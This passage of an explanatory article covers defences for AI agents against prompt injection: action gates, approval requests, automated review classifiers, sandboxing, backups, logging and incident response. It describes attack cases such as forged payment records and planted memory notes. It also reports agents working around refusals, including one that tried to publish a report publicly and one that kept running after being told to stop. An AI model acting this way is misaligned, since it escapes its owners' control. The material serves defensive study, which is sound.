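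The results also don't rule out training as a method. Nasr and colleagues note that in image recognition, training has produced meaningful robustness only when it generated new attacks as it went along, and only against the kinds of attack it used. The defences they broke were trained on attacks that were weak or prepared in advance. OpenAI's loop and the training in *IH-Challenge*, which Milad Nasr also worked on, both generate attacks against the current model.

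### Adaptive tests since then

Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on five models with a much weaker attacker, which doesn't know which defence it faces, sees only whether an attempt succeeded, and makes few attempts. PIGuard had blocked every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of the adaptive attacks succeeded, well below the 71% in the earlier test. The two set-ups differ in more than the attacker, but the gap is consistent with the idea that a defence a well-equipped team can break still stops many attempts by a less capable one.

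Five of the ten defences had kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero on that model, which is now old. The adaptive attacks got through all of these except Progent, which limits the agent's tool calls to those the user's request requires, so it doesn't need to recognise an attack.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar division. An automated attacker had hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from a model and made more than 20,000 attacks across nine set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. With their default safety settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed all the secrets within ten rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed them later. The set-up that held used ordinary code to check each reply before delivery, and it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Code can easily catch a secret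 whose form is known in advance, but an agent's owner can't list every harmful message or purchase in the same way.

Defences outside the model also need this kind of test. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) calls confidence in them premature, because researchers have mostly measured them against fixed attacks too. When a vendor quotes a success rate, the owner can ask whether the attackers knew the defence and how many attempts they had. The adaptive test in *AttriGuard* (2026), for example, gives the attacker a description of the defence and 200 attempts at each case.

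### Lower odds or a firm boundary

OpenAI argues that steady hardening is worthwhile even without a complete solution, because if each round of training makes attacks harder to find and more expensive, fewer people will attempt them and fewer attempts will succeed. Tests of recent models give this some support. On Gray Swan's newer benchmark, for instance, attacks succeeded less often against Claude Opus 5 than against Opus 4.8. Most of the instructions planted on the web are also copied and crude, so resisting familiar attacks protects an agent from most of those it will encounter there.

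Many security researchers reply that a low attack success rate is the wrong kind of protection. An attacker can choose a target and keep trying, so a low rate for each attempt may not protect the target for long. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* calls prompt injection in an agent with tools "an authorization problem, not a content problem". On this view, the system should check whether someone with authority has approved a payment, however innocent the text that prompted it looks. David C of the NCSC and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also want limits that hold after an attack has fooled the model.

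The team that broke the twelve defences included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the disagreement isn't simply between companies and academics. Much of it depends on how large a single loss can be. Suppose an agent faces ten attacks a month, and training cuts the success rate from 5% to 0.5%. If each success costs £150, the expected loss falls from £75 a month to £7.50, which many firms could accept. If a second agent facing the same attacks can empty the workshop's £40,000 account, the same training still leaves about a 5% chance of losing everything in any given month. OpenAI's approach may be enough for the first agent. The researchers are right about the second, and no plausible improvement in the model would make it sensible to run.

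Training and marking are most valuable where code can't check the result. The workshop's search session has no logins, private data or means of payment, but a planted sentence could still put a poor supplier at the top of its comparison. Separating planning from reading doesn't prevent this either. A model that ignores such a sentence 99 times in 100 is better than one that ignores it 9 times in 10, and apart from her own reading, the owner has little else to rely on here.

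Detectors are most useful when a false alarm does little harm. Nasr and colleagues, who broke every detector they tried, still recommend them for blocking unsophisticated attacks. If the search session reads 3,000 pages a month, a detector that flags 1% of clean pages will raise about 30 false alarms. If the software discards those pages and the agent reads others, the owner may never notice. In the purchasing inbox, a discarded email could be a supplier's notice that a delivery will be late, so the software can instead set flagged emails aside for the owner to read herself, without showing them to the agent.

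## Checking each action before it runs

A filter has to judge a text before anyone knows what the agent will do with it. An action gate waits until the model has proposed a tool call, then decides whether the runtime may carry it out. In LivePI, their test of a working OpenClaw installation, Zhao and colleagues define the gate as a function of the context C and the proposed call u:

gate(C, u) = allow, review or block

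The gate allows each proposed call, blocks it, or holds it for a person to review. Because the gate sits outside the model, an attacker who has manipulated the model must still get the model to propose a call that the gate accepts.

### What the gate inspects

The tool's name tells the gate very little. OpenClaw's shell tool can list the files in a folder, or it can read a private key and send it to a stranger. A gate that went by name would have to allow both or interrupt the user for both. It needs the details of the call and some record of what happened earlier in the session. For the joinery workshop's agent, the differences might look like this:

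| What the gate inspects | A call it allows | A call it reviews or blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | List the files in the orders folder | Read the file of saved passwords |
| Destination | Email the firm's accountant | Send the same email to an unknown address |
| Cost | Order glue for £60 | Order glue for £600 |
| Earlier events | Fetch a web page at the start of a session | Fetch a page after opening customer records |

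In LivePI's gate, each rule returns its own verdict, and the gate applies the strictest one. Some rules look for combinations. For example, a command that contacts the network may only need review, but the gate blocks it if part of its text is also disguised. After too many blocked calls in one session, the gate blocks every later call.

The gate also marks a session once it has accessed sensitive material, then sends for review any later call that could move data. An owner would want it to mark sessions that have read untrusted content too, since an agent can pay a stranger without having opened a sensitive file. The origin labels used in information-flow control would let the gate check whether each value in a call came from a sensitive or untrusted source.

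### Seven rules and 899 calls

LivePI's defence has two layers. The first searches incoming text for wording typical of planted instructions and passes its findings on. The second is the gate, which applies general rules and seven that the researchers wrote for this installation. Those seven cover wallet files, firewall settings, email, sensitive documents, passwords and keys, sharing with outside destinations, and system configuration.

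Zhao and colleagues reran their attacks on GPT-5.3-Codex with both layers switched on. None succeeded, compared with 27.2% before. To measure how much the defence interfered with normal use, they also ran 123 ordinary tasks from PinchBench, a benchmark for OpenClaw agents. Of 899 tool calls, the gate sent 8 to review and blocked 1.

The researchers say they fitted the rules to LivePI's attacks and don't claim general protection. The seven rules list the things those attackers wanted, such as wallet files and control of the firewall. An attack on something unlisted, such as the workshop's stock spreadsheet, might be checked only against the general rules. The researchers tested one model and didn't write new attacks to get past the gate. The interruption rate may also be higher in other installations, because the custom rules didn't cover many of the tools used in the ordinary tasks.

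The result of zero also depends on the person refusing each call sent to review, because those calls count as intercepted.

### Rules drawn from the user's request

LivePI's rules stay the same whatever the user asks for, but *ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), from a separate team at Singapore Management University, derives new rules for each task. Before the agent opens anything from outside, the model reads the user's request and lists the websites, folders and commands the task needs. The user checks the list and can correct it.

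Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise some blog posts and save the summary. The rules allow access to the blog's website and the reports folder, and forbid shell commands. One of the posts may still get the model to propose a command that sends off a private key, but the gate blocks it because the rules were set before the model read the post. Calls the rules don't cover go to the user, and the gate blocks them if she doesn't answer in time, which matters when the agent works overnight.

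The team tested ClawGuard in OpenClaw with five models. The first three rows below are averages across the models, and the last row gives the range.

| Where the attack text was | Attacks prevented without ClawGuard | Attacks prevented with ClawGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Skill files | 56.7% | 86.7% |
| Connected tools, first benchmark | 62.1% | 89.5% |
| Connected tools, second benchmark | 75.9% | 94.2% |
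| Web pages and local files | 92.8% to 100% | 99.1% to 100% |

The models already resisted nearly all the web attacks, which came from published benchmarks, so ClawGuard made little difference there. It helped most against attacks through skills and connected tools, whose text looks like part of the task.

Some of the skill attacks that still worked involved no suspicious call. One skill told the agent to give environmentally friendly websites a high score without reviewing them. Another had it delete paragraphs that mentioned climate or diversity from a document it was editing. The agent used only the files and tools that the task needed, so a gate that checks each call couldn't detect that the resulting work was dishonest.

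ClawGuard reduces agents' performance on ordinary tasks less when the user grants approvals. Agents kept 87.4% of their usual performance when every approval request was refused, and 95.1% with up to three approvals per task. But the security tests refused every request automatically, so the protection shown in the table wasn't measured at the 95.1% setting, and a user who grants approvals could let some of the attacks through. Zhao, Li and colleagues didn't measure how burdensome approvals become over long use. At three per task, an agent that does 20 tasks a day could request 60 approvals a day.

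### Five interruptions a day or five hundred

If an agent makes 500 tool calls a day, LivePI's rate of 1% means about five interruptions, compared with 500 if a person approves every call. At 30 seconds for a proper review, five interruptions take about two and a half minutes a day, and 500 take more than four hours.

Hardly anyone will spend four hours a day checking actions, and approval rates suggest that people don't. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness.

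A controlled study tested attention more directly. A research company hired 1,053 testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers had no code of their own at stake, so people protecting their own code might do better. Anthropic also published the study to justify replacing approval requests with an automated check. Independent results aren't reassuring either. In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who decided on actions one at a time approved 40.3% of those that went beyond the task. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026)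 examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, actions went through without anyone reviewing them, and in 31 the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Some reports had both problems.

Writing rules in advance isn't an easy solution for ordinary users. Among the first 94 participants in the permission experiment, rules that people wrote themselves blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case decisions. Only 16 people wrote rules, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, LivePI's result shows how well seven rules can work when security researchers write them knowing what the attacks are. Most owners would be better off starting from a vendor's defaults.

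If ten harmful calls go to review by someone as inattentive as the testers, eight or nine will run. The gate should therefore block any action that has no legitimate use, such as the workshop agent changing a supplier's bank details, rather than send it for review.

### A classifier in place of a person

Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have used auto mode, in which a second model, a classifier, decides whether actions can run. Harmless tools and edits inside the project folder run without this check. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend auto mode to most of its Claude apps.

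The classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward a bad decision, and it removes tool results so that text planted in them doesn't reach the classifier. The classifier can flag an attempt to send passwords to an outside address without seeing the web page that prompted it. But it can't check where a value came from, such as whether the agent looked up or invented the number of a job it is canceling.

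The system wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions among 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent did more than the user had authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. A request to "clean up" a proposed code change, for example, doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history.

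The classifier still did much better than the testers. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands they saw, and they caught only six that it let through. In a later test by Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 planted instructions succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate was only 0.09% with the checks switched off, so the models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks, and the test is limited evidence that the checks help. The result for OpenAI's Codex is better evidence about automated review. With GPT-5.6 Sol, attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when the agent had full access and 5.83% when OpenAI's reviewing model checked its actions.

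Automated review seems a good replacement for approvals that nobody reads, but a weaker one for a careful person. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes themselves. OpenAI's guide for companies says that advisory checks, such as a reviewing model, should never be the only protection against an effect that mustn't happen automatically. For the workshop, a classifier could handle routine calls, but the spending caps and the list of forbidden actions should stay in ordinary code.

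### What an approval request has to show

Some actions will still need a person's approval, so the wording of the request matters. In the data injection tests, Claude in Chrome showed its user a permission request before clicking the wrong button. According to Choi and colleagues, the request was only to click an element, and it didn't identify the element or give a reason. The user would have seen the same request for a "Read More" button as for a "Buy Now" button.

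The coding agents gave their users far more to read, but the agents' reasoning was based on the forgeries, so it read like a sensible account of a routine step. A developer could have found the forgery by opening the discussion herself, but she would then have been doing the work she had given to the agent.

The request should therefore be based on something other than the model's own account. In the shopping case, the software's table of buttons was correct, so a few lines of ordinary code could have displayed the words "Buy Now" and the price.

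The same reasoning determines what else the request should show. The person needs to see the action's exact effect in case the model chose the wrong action, the payee or address in case the recipient is wrong, and the origin of each value in case the model relied on a false fact. She also needs to know whether the action can be undone so that she can judge how carefully to check it.

Suppose an employee at the workshop types 100 instead of 10 in the stock spreadsheet, and the agent proposes an order for 100 boxes of screws. "The agent wants to use the ordering tool because screws are running low" would be true, and the owner would probably approve it. A useful request would look more like this:

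| What the owner sees | Where the gate gets it |
|---|---|
| Order 100 boxes of 50 mm screws, £620 in total | The proposed call |
| Approved supplier, delivery to the workshop | The catalogue that only she can edit |
| Quantity from the stock spreadsheet, changed yesterday; last order was for 10 | The value's origin label and the order history |
| Free to cancel until dispatch this afternoon | The supplier's terms, which she entered |

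The third line gives the mistake away. An origin label would have exposed the forged maintainer's comment too.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, also proposes showing whether an action is recoverable, with stronger warnings or a second confirmation for actions that aren't. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes tools that let the user edit a proposal as well as accept or reject it. With such a tool, the workshop's owner could change 100 to 10 and approve the order.

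A user's approval should apply only to the exact call they approved. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research showing that the action a user approves can differ from the one the agent carries out. To prevent this, the gate can store the approved call, run the stored copy, and ask the user again if the price or recipient changes. Approving a script is riskier because the file's name doesn't show what code it contains.

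Some tools ask the user to approve a whole plan at once. People seem to read plans, since Claude Code's users reject 39% of them but only 3% of individual requests. Part of that gap must come from disagreements about how to do the job rather than about safety. An approved plan protects the user only if the tool blocks actions that depart from it, because a page read after approval could still mislead the agent.

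### Letting the receiving system check

A gate can inspect a tool call in detail and still lack the fact that determines whether the call should run. *From Recon to Free Flights* (Amit, 2026), a post for the security company Akamai, gives an example with a fictional AI travel agent that takes payment for a flight and then books it. The booking tool requires a transaction number, which normally comes from the payment tool. In the attack, a dishonest customer inserts a forged payment record into the conversation. The model treats the payment as complete and requests a ticket with the false number.

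A gate would receive a booking request with a transaction number in the right place, but the payment database holds no such transaction. If the booking system checks that database before issuing a ticket, the attack fails even if the model has been completely fooled. Amit concludes that the model should never make the final decision on such a question and that every system behind an agent should validate its own inputs.

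Besides checking that the number exists, the booking system should confirm that the payment succeeded, covers the price of this flight, belongs to this customer, and hasn't been used for an earlier ticket. Without the last check, one real payment could buy several tickets. The Australian gym's booking site lacked a simpler check when it let an agent cancel a stranger's place without verifying who was making the request.

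Amit's case is a thought experiment, so it doesn't show how many real booking systems omit these checks. The same principle applies in ordinary web security, where a shop's server doesn't accept a price just because the customer's browser sent it. A company that puts an agent in front of an old internal system may lack this protection if the system was built to accept whatever staff entered.

The system that receives an action can't replace this check, though. When the misled shopping agent clicks "Buy Now", the shop receives a valid order from a logged-in customer who can pay. Only the user's side has a record that she asked for a summary of the reviews.

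### Signs that a gate is failing

The request about the screws takes several seconds to read, so if the log shows that the owner approves such requests within a second, she isn't reading them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that when approval is a formality, an agent has more autonomy than its settings suggest. It recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. A low rejection rate can mean either that reviewers are careless or that the agent makes few mistakes, so the paper also recommends planting wrong but harmless proposals to see whether reviewers notice. Software stops these proposals before they take effect. At the workshop, an employee could plant a request with an absurd quantity once a month.

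Exceptions also weaken the gate, because it checks fewer actions each time a user clicks "don't ask again". By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a standing permission for shell commands, and the share was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. A narrow exception, such as one for a program that tidies the layout of code, does little harm, but an exception for all Python scripts covers anything the agent can write in Python, which is nearly everything. Auto mode therefore ignores such broad permissions. Owners of other agents can give each exception an expiry date, so that it lapses unless someone still needs it.

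The third sign is a series of actions that each fall just below a limit. The workshop's agent can place orders of up to £150 without approval. If it needs £390 worth of timber, it can place three orders of £130, and the owner never sees a request. The weekly cap of £400 doesn't stop this either. The gate has to add up related orders. If a is the new order and S is the total already ordered from the same supplier in the past seven days without her approval, the gate should ask her whenever

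a + S > £150

The second £130 order brings the total to £260, so it goes to review. Two legitimate small orders in the same week may also trigger a review, which seems an acceptable drawback.

An agent can split an order even when no attacker is involved. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another way forward when they are refused a permission. This is useful if the other way avoids sensitive data, but not if the user objected to the whole idea. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but auto mode stopped it. Claude Code also returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The person who takes over should look at what the agent was trying to achieve, because a decision on the latest call alone won't settle much if the agent is about to try the same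 thing with another tool.

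## Limiting the damage and undoing it

If a harmful tool call gets past the model's training, the filters and the gate, and the runtime carries it out, the damage depends on what the agent can reach, how long it runs before someone stops it, and how much of the effect the owner can undo. OpenAI uses the term "effective blast radius" for the harm that is still possible after every enforced control has been applied. An agent that leaks one customer record a minute will leak ten if someone stops it after ten minutes, and 960 if it runs unnoticed for 16 hours. The owner can improve all three factors in advance without knowing what the attack will look like.

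### Four layers of isolation

In HiddenLayer's demonstration, a web page caused an OpenClaw agent to download and run a script. *Case Study* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), explains that an OpenClaw agent by default has the privileges of the user account that installed it. Such a script on the workshop owner's laptop could therefore read her accounts, saved passwords and family photographs.

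The first layer is a separate machine or container. A container gives a program its own files and processes but shares the core of the operating system, the kernel, with the host computer. A virtual machine simulates a whole computer with its own kernel. IMDA warns that neither may be enough without other safeguards, and that programs can escape from containers through the shared kernel. A cheap second computer avoids that problem. This layer stops the script from reading or deleting the files on her laptop, but it doesn't stop a payment through an account the agent is logged in to, because the shop or bank receives a valid request.

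Giving the agent its own accounts limits what an attacker can do with its logins. If the agent uses its owner's personal mailbox, an attacker who controls the agent can request password resets for the owner's other accounts and read the emails that arrive. If the agent has its own address, the attacker can read only the mail sent to that address. But the attacker can still use it to email the firm's suppliers, who will see what looks like a genuine message from the firm.

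The third layer is to keep credentials short-lived and out of the model's context. IMDA recommends giving the agent a placeholder instead of a real key. A proxy, a program that all the agent's outgoing requests pass through, replaces the placeholder with the real key from a secure store. Thoughtworks describes a virtual machine called Gondolin that works this way. An attacker who copies everything the agent can see then gets no key to use later. However, the proxy adds the real key to harmful requests as well as useful ones. It must also add each key only to requests for the service that issued it. Otherwise, an attacker could have the agent send the placeholder to the attacker's own server, and the proxy would replace it with the real key.

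A list of permitted network destinations would stop the script from sending files to an unknown server, or from fetching new instructions there every half hour as HiddenLayer's script did. It doesn't stop leaks through permitted sites. If the list includes GitHub, the agent can publish a confidential file on a public page there. Such a list is also hard to use when an agent has to search the open web. The workshop avoids this problem because only its search session needs the open web, and that session has nothing private to leak.

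The agent must not be able to change these layers, the logs, or the switch that stops it. IMDA also recommends testing the layers by having the agent attempt something forbidden, because a setting elsewhere in the system can make a network rule ineffective.

### What OpenClaw isolates

OpenClaw's central process, the Gateway, receives messages, holds credentials and starts the agents. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, as of October 2026, a normal installation accepts connections only from the same computer. The container versions, however, accept outside connections by default. Most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code instead of passing on the message, and group chats need the owner's approval.

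OpenClaw's tools run directly on the host computer until the owner switches on the sandbox. Its documentation page *Sandboxing*, from May, says the sandbox covers running commands, reading and changing files, and optionally the browser. The Gateway and any tools the owner has exempted still run outside it. The documentation calls the sandbox "not a perfect security boundary".

The sandbox can be off, cover every session, or cover every session except the owner's main conversation. Covering every session is safer. In the January version that Zhang and colleagues tested, the scheduled background checks ran in the main conversation, so with that conversation exempt, a session that reads strangers' posts could run outside the sandbox.

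The sandbox is fairly strict once it is on. OpenClaw's *Docker backend* gives the October defaults for tool containers, which have no network access and can't alter their own system files. The sandboxed browser, which opens strangers' pages, needs a network, so it can't use the strictest setting. The sandbox also doesn't restrict messages. By default, an agent with the messaging tool can send messages across conversations and services, so text it reads in Slack could influence what it sends on WhatsApp.

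OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* advises owners to treat links, attachments and pasted instructions as hostile. It recommends a strong model as the first and cheapest layer, with enforced limits wherever the owner couldn't accept a failure. It also suggests a separate reader agent, with few or no tools, to summarize untrusted content for the main agent. A summary could still carry an attack, and because OpenClaw lets every agent message every other by default, the owner also has to restrict which agents the reader can contact.

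### The criticism of version 2.0

The Register reviewed OpenClaw 2.0 on 31 August 2026, under the headline *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire*. It objected that the sandbox was off by default and that OpenClaw stored passwords and keys unencrypted. It also found that the new shared sessions, in which several people work with one agent, had no security boundary at the network or file-system level. In its view, the release made OpenClaw easier for more people to install without making it secure by default.

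TechSpot also reported that the sandbox was still off, and in September OpenClaw's documentation still described it as opt-in. Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (2026) reports that the developers say the sharing controls are not a security boundary.

OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* recommends encrypting the whole disk and restricting who can open the files that hold secrets. Disk encryption protects the secrets if a laptop is stolen while switched off, but it doesn't stop a program running under the owner's login from reading them. Encrypting just the secrets file might not help much more, because the Gateway has to be able to decrypt it, and an attacker with the same access may be able to as well. A better option is to keep the secrets in a separate service. OpenClaw 2.0 added optional support for the password manager 1Password, and TechSpot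 reports that it also hides credential requests so that secrets don't enter the chat or the model's context.

The project doesn't seem to have replied to the review directly, but its documentation maintains that OpenClaw "ships with conservative defaults". The defaults do limit who can talk to the agent. The Register's objection to the missing sandbox is also fair, and it concerns what the agent can do once something has misled it. This matters more for an agent that reads the open web, because an instruction planted on a page can reach the agent without a pairing code.

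However, according to OpenClaw's *Release notes*, a later change lets agents with session tools read and search other agents' conversations on the same Gateway unless the owner restricts this. The workshop's three sessions were supposed to share nothing. If they run as three agents on one Gateway, the search agent might be able to read the correspondence agent's confidential prices. The owner should restrict this access or use separate Gateways, which the project says are necessary for users who don't trust each other.

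The most substantial response may be a separate product, the free platform described in IT-Administrator's *OpenClaw Enterprise*. It separates trusted from untrusted work and adds sandboxing, fine-grained permissions and central control. OpenAI started the platform and then handed it to the OpenClaw Foundation. It hasn't reached version 1.0, and the foundation considers it suitable for internal pilot projects.

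### NanoClaw and Microsoft's advice

NanoClaw, a rival to OpenClaw, runs its agents in containers as part of its basic design. This is an advantage over an optional sandbox, because many owners never change a default. VentureBeat wrote in August that NanoClaw offers attackers fewer points of entry than OpenClaw 2.0 and might appeal to organisations that want a narrower security boundary. But running in a container doesn't prevent an agent with a shop login from placing the wrong order.

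Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (February 2026) goes further than either design and says OpenClaw isn't suitable for an ordinary personal or work computer. It advises anyone who still wants to try it to put the whole installation, including the Gateway, on a dedicated virtual machine or separate computer. It also recommends giving the agent its own accounts with few privileges and access only to non-sensitive data, checking the agent's saved instructions regularly, and being ready to wipe and rebuild the machine.

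The advice is six months older than version 2.0, but most of it doesn't depend on the version. Its main drawback is that it makes an agent less useful. A personal assistant without access to sensitive data can't do much with its owner's inbox, so many owners will follow the advice only in part. The joinery workshop could follow most of it with a second computer, a purchasing address and copies of the few files the agent needs, but the confidential quotes in its correspondence session would still break the rule on data.

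### Making actions reversible

Isolation still lets the agent take the actions it is meant to take. The owner can often delay when those actions take effect or make them reversible.

A draft lets a person stop a message before anyone receives it, but OpenAI points out that this protects less than it seems to. An agent that drafts replies to customers may already have read sensitive records, and it could disclose them by another route, such as a web request, even while the draft is held.

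Soft deletion moves a file or email to a bin and keeps it there for a fixed period, say 30 days. An agent that tidies an inbox needs permission to move mail to the bin, but not to empty it. For files that the agent edits, version history keeps earlier versions that can be restored.

A snapshot records the state of a whole machine or folder at one moment, so the owner can restore that state in minutes. But an agent with administrator rights on that machine may be able to delete the snapshots too, so a backup should be somewhere the agent can't reach. One way is to have another computer fetch the files, so that the agent's machine never stores a login for the backup. A folder that synchronises with the cloud is not a substitute for a backup, because it also copies deletions.

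The owner also needs older backups of the agent's memory. If a false instruction enters the memory on 1 March and causes harm on 22 March, the last seven daily backups will all contain it, but a monthly backup from February won't.

Microsoft distinguishes two kinds of OpenClaw backup. A copy of the workspace folder holds the agent's working state without its credentials. A copy of the whole OpenClaw folder also holds the credentials, which makes restoring easier but makes the backup worth stealing. The October release added full backups. Help Net Security explains that upgrading OpenClaw is only partly reversible, because version 2.0 moved conversations into a database and owners who return to an older version won't see conversations they started after the move. Owners should make a backup and check that it works before they upgrade.

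Restoring a backup cannot make a confidential price secret again once a competitor has read it. Only isolating the agent, or never giving it the price, protects against this kind of leak.

### A payment that waits

A delay limits the damage only if someone uses it to check for errors. Without that check, even a fixed program for Harwood Timber's invoices would pay a false total of £1,900 instead of £190.

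The owner adds a 24-hour hold to payments. When the program schedules one, it immediately texts her the supplier, the amount and the usual amount. She reads work messages at eight on weekday mornings. If the program schedules a payment at three on Thursday afternoon, she has seven hours to cancel it after reading the text on Friday, but if it schedules one on Friday afternoon, the money leaves on Saturday and she finds out on Monday. The program should release payments at noon on the next working day, which gives her at least four hours to cancel.

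Suppose she reads 90% of the texts before the deadline and spots 70% of the false totals in those she reads. She then cancels 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of the false payments, and the average loss per false payment falls from £1,710 to £633.

If the program needed her approval instead, a payment would not go through if she missed the text. With the same attention, she would wrongly approve only 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of the false payments, and the average loss would be £462. But one genuine invoice in ten would also go unpaid until she noticed the text. A delay therefore suits routine payments that the firm could afford to lose, and approval suits large ones.

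The text message warning the owner about a payment and the button for cancelling it must both work without the agent. An agent with access to the owner's inbox could delete a warning sent by email. Summer Yue's agent kept going after she ordered it to stop, so the owner should be able to cancel the payment in the payment program or at the bank.

### What the log has to record

In an example from IMDA, an attacker plants two notes for an agent. One is an instruction to collect all relevant data in one place when preparing a financial report. The other is an instruction to export any such collection to an outside backup. Each looks reasonable. Weeks later, someone asks for a report, and the agent sends the firm's accounts to a stranger. A log of that day's actions would show the export but not the notes that caused it.

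| What the log records | What it helps an investigator find |
|---|---|
| Who or what started the run | Whether anyone asked for the action |
| Each item the agent read, with its source, the time and a saved copy | The text behind the action, even if the page has since changed |
| Each tool call, with its full details and destination | What the agent sent, and to whom |
| The gate's decision, and what any approver saw | Why the controls let it through |
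| The receiving system's response | Whether the action took effect |
| Each change to memory, skills, schedules and settings, and the session that made it | Earlier sessions that prepared the action |
| The versions of the model, software and skills | How to reproduce the failure |

The first five rows broadly follow OpenAI's minimum for companies. In IMDA's example, the sixth row leads back to the two notes.

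OpenAI also wants firms to limit or redact sensitive content in logs, since a log of everything the agent reads is worth stealing. But redaction can also remove the planted instruction that an investigator needs to find. A reasonable compromise is to keep the full text for a few months where only investigators can open it, and to put references to it in the everyday log. If the firm deletes the text after a week, it can't trace an instruction that stayed in the agent's memory for three weeks.

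By default, OpenClaw writes its log to a temporary folder, which IMDA says the computer clears at every restart, so the owner should choose a permanent location and copy the log to another machine. Version 2.0 added records of decisions on tool actions and a ledger of standing approvals. It also has an incognito mode, off by default, that skips the normal transcript, so an agent that can spend money or send messages shouldn't run in that mode.

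### After a suspected compromise

Suppose the firm in IMDA's example discovers the export by noticing an unfamiliar address in its sent mail, but doesn't yet know about the two notes. The order of the next steps matters because some of them destroy evidence needed for others.

1. **Stop the agent from outside.** On OpenClaw, this means ending the Gateway process, and the Mac app too if that app keeps the Gateway running. If the agent runs in a virtual machine, the firm can pause the machine and save its state.

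2. **Revoke the agent's credentials, from a different computer.** OpenAI warns that stopping an agent may leave a key it has already passed to another service valid, while revoking a key doesn't stop work already under way. OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* lists the Gateway's own passwords, the chat services' credentials and the keys for the language model. The firm should add every account the agent could use. If money has gone, someone should phone the bank at this point.

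3. **Preserve the records before restarting or cleaning anything.** OpenClaw's instructions still give the old location for conversation transcripts, although version 2.0 keeps them in a database. Copying the entire OpenClaw folder captures both. The logs are in the temporary folder by default, so they need a separate copy. The firm should protect these copies as carefully as its passwords.

4. **Find the content that caused the action.** An investigator can search the records for the stranger's address and look for its first appearance. Here that is a note in memory, so she looks up the session that wrote the note and what the agent had read just before. Then she checks which other sessions and agents read the same thing.

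5. **Inspect everything that lasts between sessions.** That includes the agent's memory, skills and scheduled tasks. Microsoft adds new permissions for outside apps and tools that someone has approved permanently, since an attacker may keep control through settings without leaving any malicious program behind. Comparing the files with an old backup is quicker than reading them all.

6. **Restore from a clean copy.** IMDA advises rebuilding a cloud machine from a clean image, because a simple restart can leave the attacker's changes in place. The firm can then restore the agent's memory from a backup made before the first planted note. Connected services need checking as well. A rule that forwards mail to a stranger, for example, would survive the rebuild because it belongs to the mailbox.

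7. **Add the case to the tests.** The firm replays the saved text, along with reworded versions, against a copy of the rebuilt agent. It shouldn't be satisfied if the model merely ignores the text this time. The network rules or the gate should also block the export when the model does propose it.

A small firm is unlikely to work all this out well during an incident. OpenAI recommends deciding in advance who responds, how they stop the agent and what must happen before it runs again, then practising with a mock data leak. The practice might show, for example, that finding the right password and revoking the agent's access takes 40 minutes, during which the agent could do more damage.
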